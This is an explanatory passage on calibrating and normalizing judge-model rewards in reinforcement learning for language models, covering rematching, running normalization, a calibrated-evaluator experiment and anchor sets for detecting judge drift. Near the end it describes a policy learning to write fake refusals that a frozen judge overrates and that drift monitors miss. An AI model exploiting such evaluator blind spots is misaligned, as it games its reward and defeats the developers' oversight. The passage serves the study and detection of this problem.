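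Exam designers have long dealt with this problem. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) defines quantile matching for a single target population. If a stronger group takes the second version of an exam, matching the two groups' scores would make that version look easier than it is. A small set of questions shared by both versions shows how much of the difference comes from the groups (ACT, *A Comparison of Four Linear Equating Methods*, 2013). The SAT, an American university admissions test, adopted this approach in 1941. For a judge, the nearest equivalent to the shared questions is a human rating under an unchanged rubric, because it measures old and new outputs on the same scale.

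Rematching doesn't necessarily harm the policy. A non-decreasing map can't reverse the order of scores within a group, and the missing point in the average is a constant shift, which cancels. But rematching does harm anything that depends on the absolute level of the scores, such as a progress chart, a choice between checkpoints or a rule to stop training at an average of 4.

### Running means and spreads

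Most reinforcement learning programs already rescale rewards during training. They subtract an average and often divide by a standard deviation, which is the mean-and-spread calibration map with 0 and 1 in place of the human mean and spread. Like rematching, this forces the scores onto a fixed target, so the average normalized reward stays near zero whether the outputs get better or worse.

Methods differ in which scores they use to compute the statistics. GRPO uses the scores from one group. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes using the whole current batch, and *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) defines a version that subtracts a running average of all past rewards. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes dividing by the standard deviation of a rolling sum of rewards. *Reward Model Routing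 in Alignment* (2025) rescales by the 20th and 80th percentiles of past rewards, so a few extreme values can't determine the scale. None of these methods uses labels, and none changes the order of outputs within a group as long as those outputs all share the same statistics.

A changing scale also affects algorithms such as PPO, which train a second network to predict the reward, because the network's old predictions become wrong. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced PopArt, which adjusts the network's last layer to compensate. For example, when the mean is 3 and the spread is 1, a prediction of 0.5 stands for a reward of 3.5. If the mean moves to 4 and the spread to 0.5, PopArt changes the prediction to −1, which still stands for 3.5. This keeps the predictions consistent with the judge's scores, but not with human ratings.

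Quantile matching can also be done without labels. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ranks the rewards in each group and replaces them with evenly spaced quantiles of a standard normal distribution. Four outputs with different scores always get −1.15, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.15. In a group of eight, the largest possible advantage is 1.53, compared with 2.65 in GRPO. Because the method uses only ranks, as GOPO does, neither streaming nor frozen calibration would change the advantages unless it created ties.

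Xiao, Zhang and Cao (2025), in *BNPO*, argue that normalization should adapt as the policy's success rates change, which a fixed rule can't do. For right-or-wrong rewards, they estimate the current distribution of success rates across prompts. They then divide each prompt's advantages by a curve that peaks at the average success rate, with a shape chosen to minimize gradient noise. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, their method averaged 39.5% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.4% for GRPO and 38.9% for training without the division. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 48.0%, and both alternatives scored 47.1%. Gains of about a point could be noise. The argument is still reasonable for exact answer checks, because the method changes only how much each prompt counts, not which answers are correct.

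### When the scale follows the policy

If the scale changes at every step, the same text gets a different reward at different steps. In the rematching example, an output with a judge score of 4.5 gets a reward of 4.0 at the start of training and 3.0 at the end. A developer can't compare points on such a reward curve, because a flat line could mean that the policy made no progress or that it improved steadily while the scale shifted just as fast.

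Rematching also changes the differences between outputs' scores. Judge scores of 4.4 and 4.6 are 0.2 apart under the original map and 0.6 apart after rematching, although neither text has changed. If the optimizer doesn't divide rewards by their spread within the group, the reward is now three times as strong relative to the KL penalty.

Updating the scale during training can create a feedback loop. Suppose the base policy's scores for a prompt are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and training reaches the exact exponential tilt with $\beta=2$ on scores divided by their standard deviation. The standard deviation starts at 0.29, so the effective $\beta$ on the raw scores is 6.9. The new policy's scores have a standard deviation of only 0.14. If the developer recomputes the scale and trains to the new optimum, the effective $\beta$ is 14, and after another round it is 28. Each update roughly halves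 the relative strength of the KL penalty, which is supposed to limit how far the policy moves from the base policy.

Lin and colleagues avoided this by holding the reward and its scale fixed between updates. A developer who wants running normalization for the optimizer can still record the raw judge score and the score converted with one frozen map. Curves of these two scores remain comparable over time, though they can't show whether the judge is right.

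### A calibrated evaluator in an agent's feedback loop

*Calibrating the Evaluator* (Liu, 2026) tested continuous calibration in a small feedback loop. An agent has eleven strategies for answering, such as working step by step, and a weight for each. In every round, it draws a strategy according to the weights and uses it to answer a task. It also answers the same task with the step-by-step strategy, the fixed baseline, and an evaluator model picks the better answer. Under the standard rule, a win multiplies the drawn strategy's weight by 1.08 and a loss multiplies it by 0.96. The program then rescales the weights to sum to one.

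The calibrated version changes several things at once:

1. The evaluator gives a probability that one answer is better instead of a verdict.
2. Isotonic regression on the ten most recent pairs of probability and outcome corrects this number. The first ten of the 30 rounds in each phase supply the initial pairs.
3. The strategy's weight changes by $0.08\,(2c-1)$, where $c$ is the corrected probability that the strategy's answer is better. At $c=0.9$ the weight rises by 0.064, and at $c=0.5$ it stays the same.

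Liu wanted to reduce what he calls coupling, where preferences learned on one kind of task carry over to another. To measure it, he trained the weights on visual tasks alone, which gives $w_V$, and on text tasks followed by visual ones, which gives $w_{T\to V}$. The coupling is the distance between the two results relative to the size of the first:

$$\gamma_{T\to V}=\frac{\lVert w_{T\to V}-w_V\rVert}{\lVert w_V\rVert}.$$

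It is zero if the earlier text tasks left no trace. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Update rule | Text, then visual | Visual, then text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (8% up, 4% down) | 0.924 | 1.580 |
| Standard with equal steps (6% up or down) | 0.868 | 1.024 |
| Calibrated | 0.744 | 0.806 |

Compared with the standard rule, coupling fell by 20% in one direction and 49% in the other, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent and GLM5.2 as the evaluator. The percentages follow from the numbers in the paper's results table, and the table, abstract and conclusion all name these two models. The paper also gives a range of 23–31%, which doesn't match any of its results, and names a different pair of models, DeepSeek-chat and GPT-4o. That range and pair probably come from an earlier draft, so the table's figures and models are the ones to use.

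Equal steps alone, without calibration, account for 72% of the larger reduction in coupling, from 1.580 to 0.806. When a win raises a strategy's weight by 8% and a loss lowers it by 4%, the strategy gains weight if it wins more than about a third of its comparisons, so it would grow even if coin tosses decided them. Compared with the equal-step rule, calibration reduced coupling by 14% and 21%.

Even these reductions may not come from the isotonic regression, because Liu didn't test the evaluator's probabilities without it. He also doesn't say where the outcomes for the regression come from. If they are the evaluator's own verdicts, the regression fits the probabilities to those verdicts rather than to the truth. Ten pairs are also very few. If the pair with the lowest probability is a loss, isotonic regression turns every probability at or below it into zero, which makes the evaluator more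 extreme instead of more cautious.

With only five runs per version, the drop from 0.924 to 0.744 could easily be chance, even if using the same seeds for both versions reduced the noise. A companion paper, *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* (Liu, 2026), reports standard deviations of 0.55 and 0.69 between runs with another evaluator. With that much variation, the difference between two averages of five independent runs would have a standard error of about 0.35 to 0.44.

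About 0.8 of the coupling remained in both directions. Liu suggests that this may be a floor set by the evaluator's real preferences, but some of it may be random variation. In the companion paper's control, training again on the same kind of task also changed the weights, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence (a bounded measure of the difference between two distributions) of 0.049 for text and 0.119 for visual tasks. With the calibrated rule, the divergence was 0.113 when the agent ended on text and 0.108 when it ended on visual tasks. For visual tasks, the remaining coupling is therefore no larger than in the control, though the comparison is rough because the evaluators differed.

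Low coupling doesn't mean the agent's answers are good. An evaluator that always gave a probability of 0.5 would have a coupling of exactly zero, but the agent would learn nothing from it, just as it would learn nothing from the judge that gave every answer 0.52. The study doesn't report whether calibration improved the agent's answers.

The loop also differs from full policy training because it adjusts eleven weights and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The agent can choose a strategy more often, but it can't learn a new kind of answer that the evaluator overrates. The experiment gives some support for making smaller updates when the judge's scores are uncertain, but it doesn't show that a sliding calibration can stay accurate as reinforcement learning changes the policy.

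### Checking the scale with fixed anchor outputs

A developer can check whether the score scale has moved by using an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labeled outputs that the current judge periodically rescores. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses one to find out whether a change in scores comes from the product or the judge. This matters when another company hosts the judge and may update it without notice. The anchors and their labels never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge.

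Li's test can run after every new anchor score without accumulating false alarms. It tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the gap has shifted. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. An ordinary test with a 5% threshold, repeated at every step, gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams of chat answers where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for Li's test.

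Detecting small changes in the judge requires many anchor scores. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, average scores moved by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 new items, the test detected the change in only 7% of runs. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five items, it detected the change in every run on chat answers and in 83% of runs on summaries. Detection typically took about 100 anchor scores.

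When scores are used for training, developers should check whether the judge still ranks the anchors as before, as well as measuring the average gap. Two judges can rank outputs within a group differently even when their average scores are close. The same replacement moved the average correctness score by only 0.008, yet the two judges gave the same score to just 70% of the answers. Their verbosity scores had a correlation of only 0.46.

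Anchors can also show that the scale has moved. In the rematching example, suppose the anchors are base-policy outputs with an average human rating of 3.0. After rematching, the two-thirds with judge scores below 4 all get the lowest calibrated score, 1.5, and the rest average 3.0. The anchors' average calibrated score falls to 2.0, although neither the outputs nor their labels have changed.

But the anchors would give the same 2.0 whether the new outputs had improved, stayed the same or got worse. The new policy wrote none of the anchors, so they can't show how well the judge scores new kinds of output. If the judge and its map are frozen, the anchor scores look normal throughout training even if the policy has learned to write fake refusals. Li's product monitor wouldn't detect this either, because it assumes the judge's scores are correct and raises an alarm only when they fall.

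Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time in case the rating standard changes. During reinforcement learning, the developer also needs to add labelled outputs from the current policy and keep the old anchors as a separate set. If the judge's scores still match human labels on the old set but are too high on the new one, the judge hasn't changed, and the policy has moved to outputs that the judge overrates.
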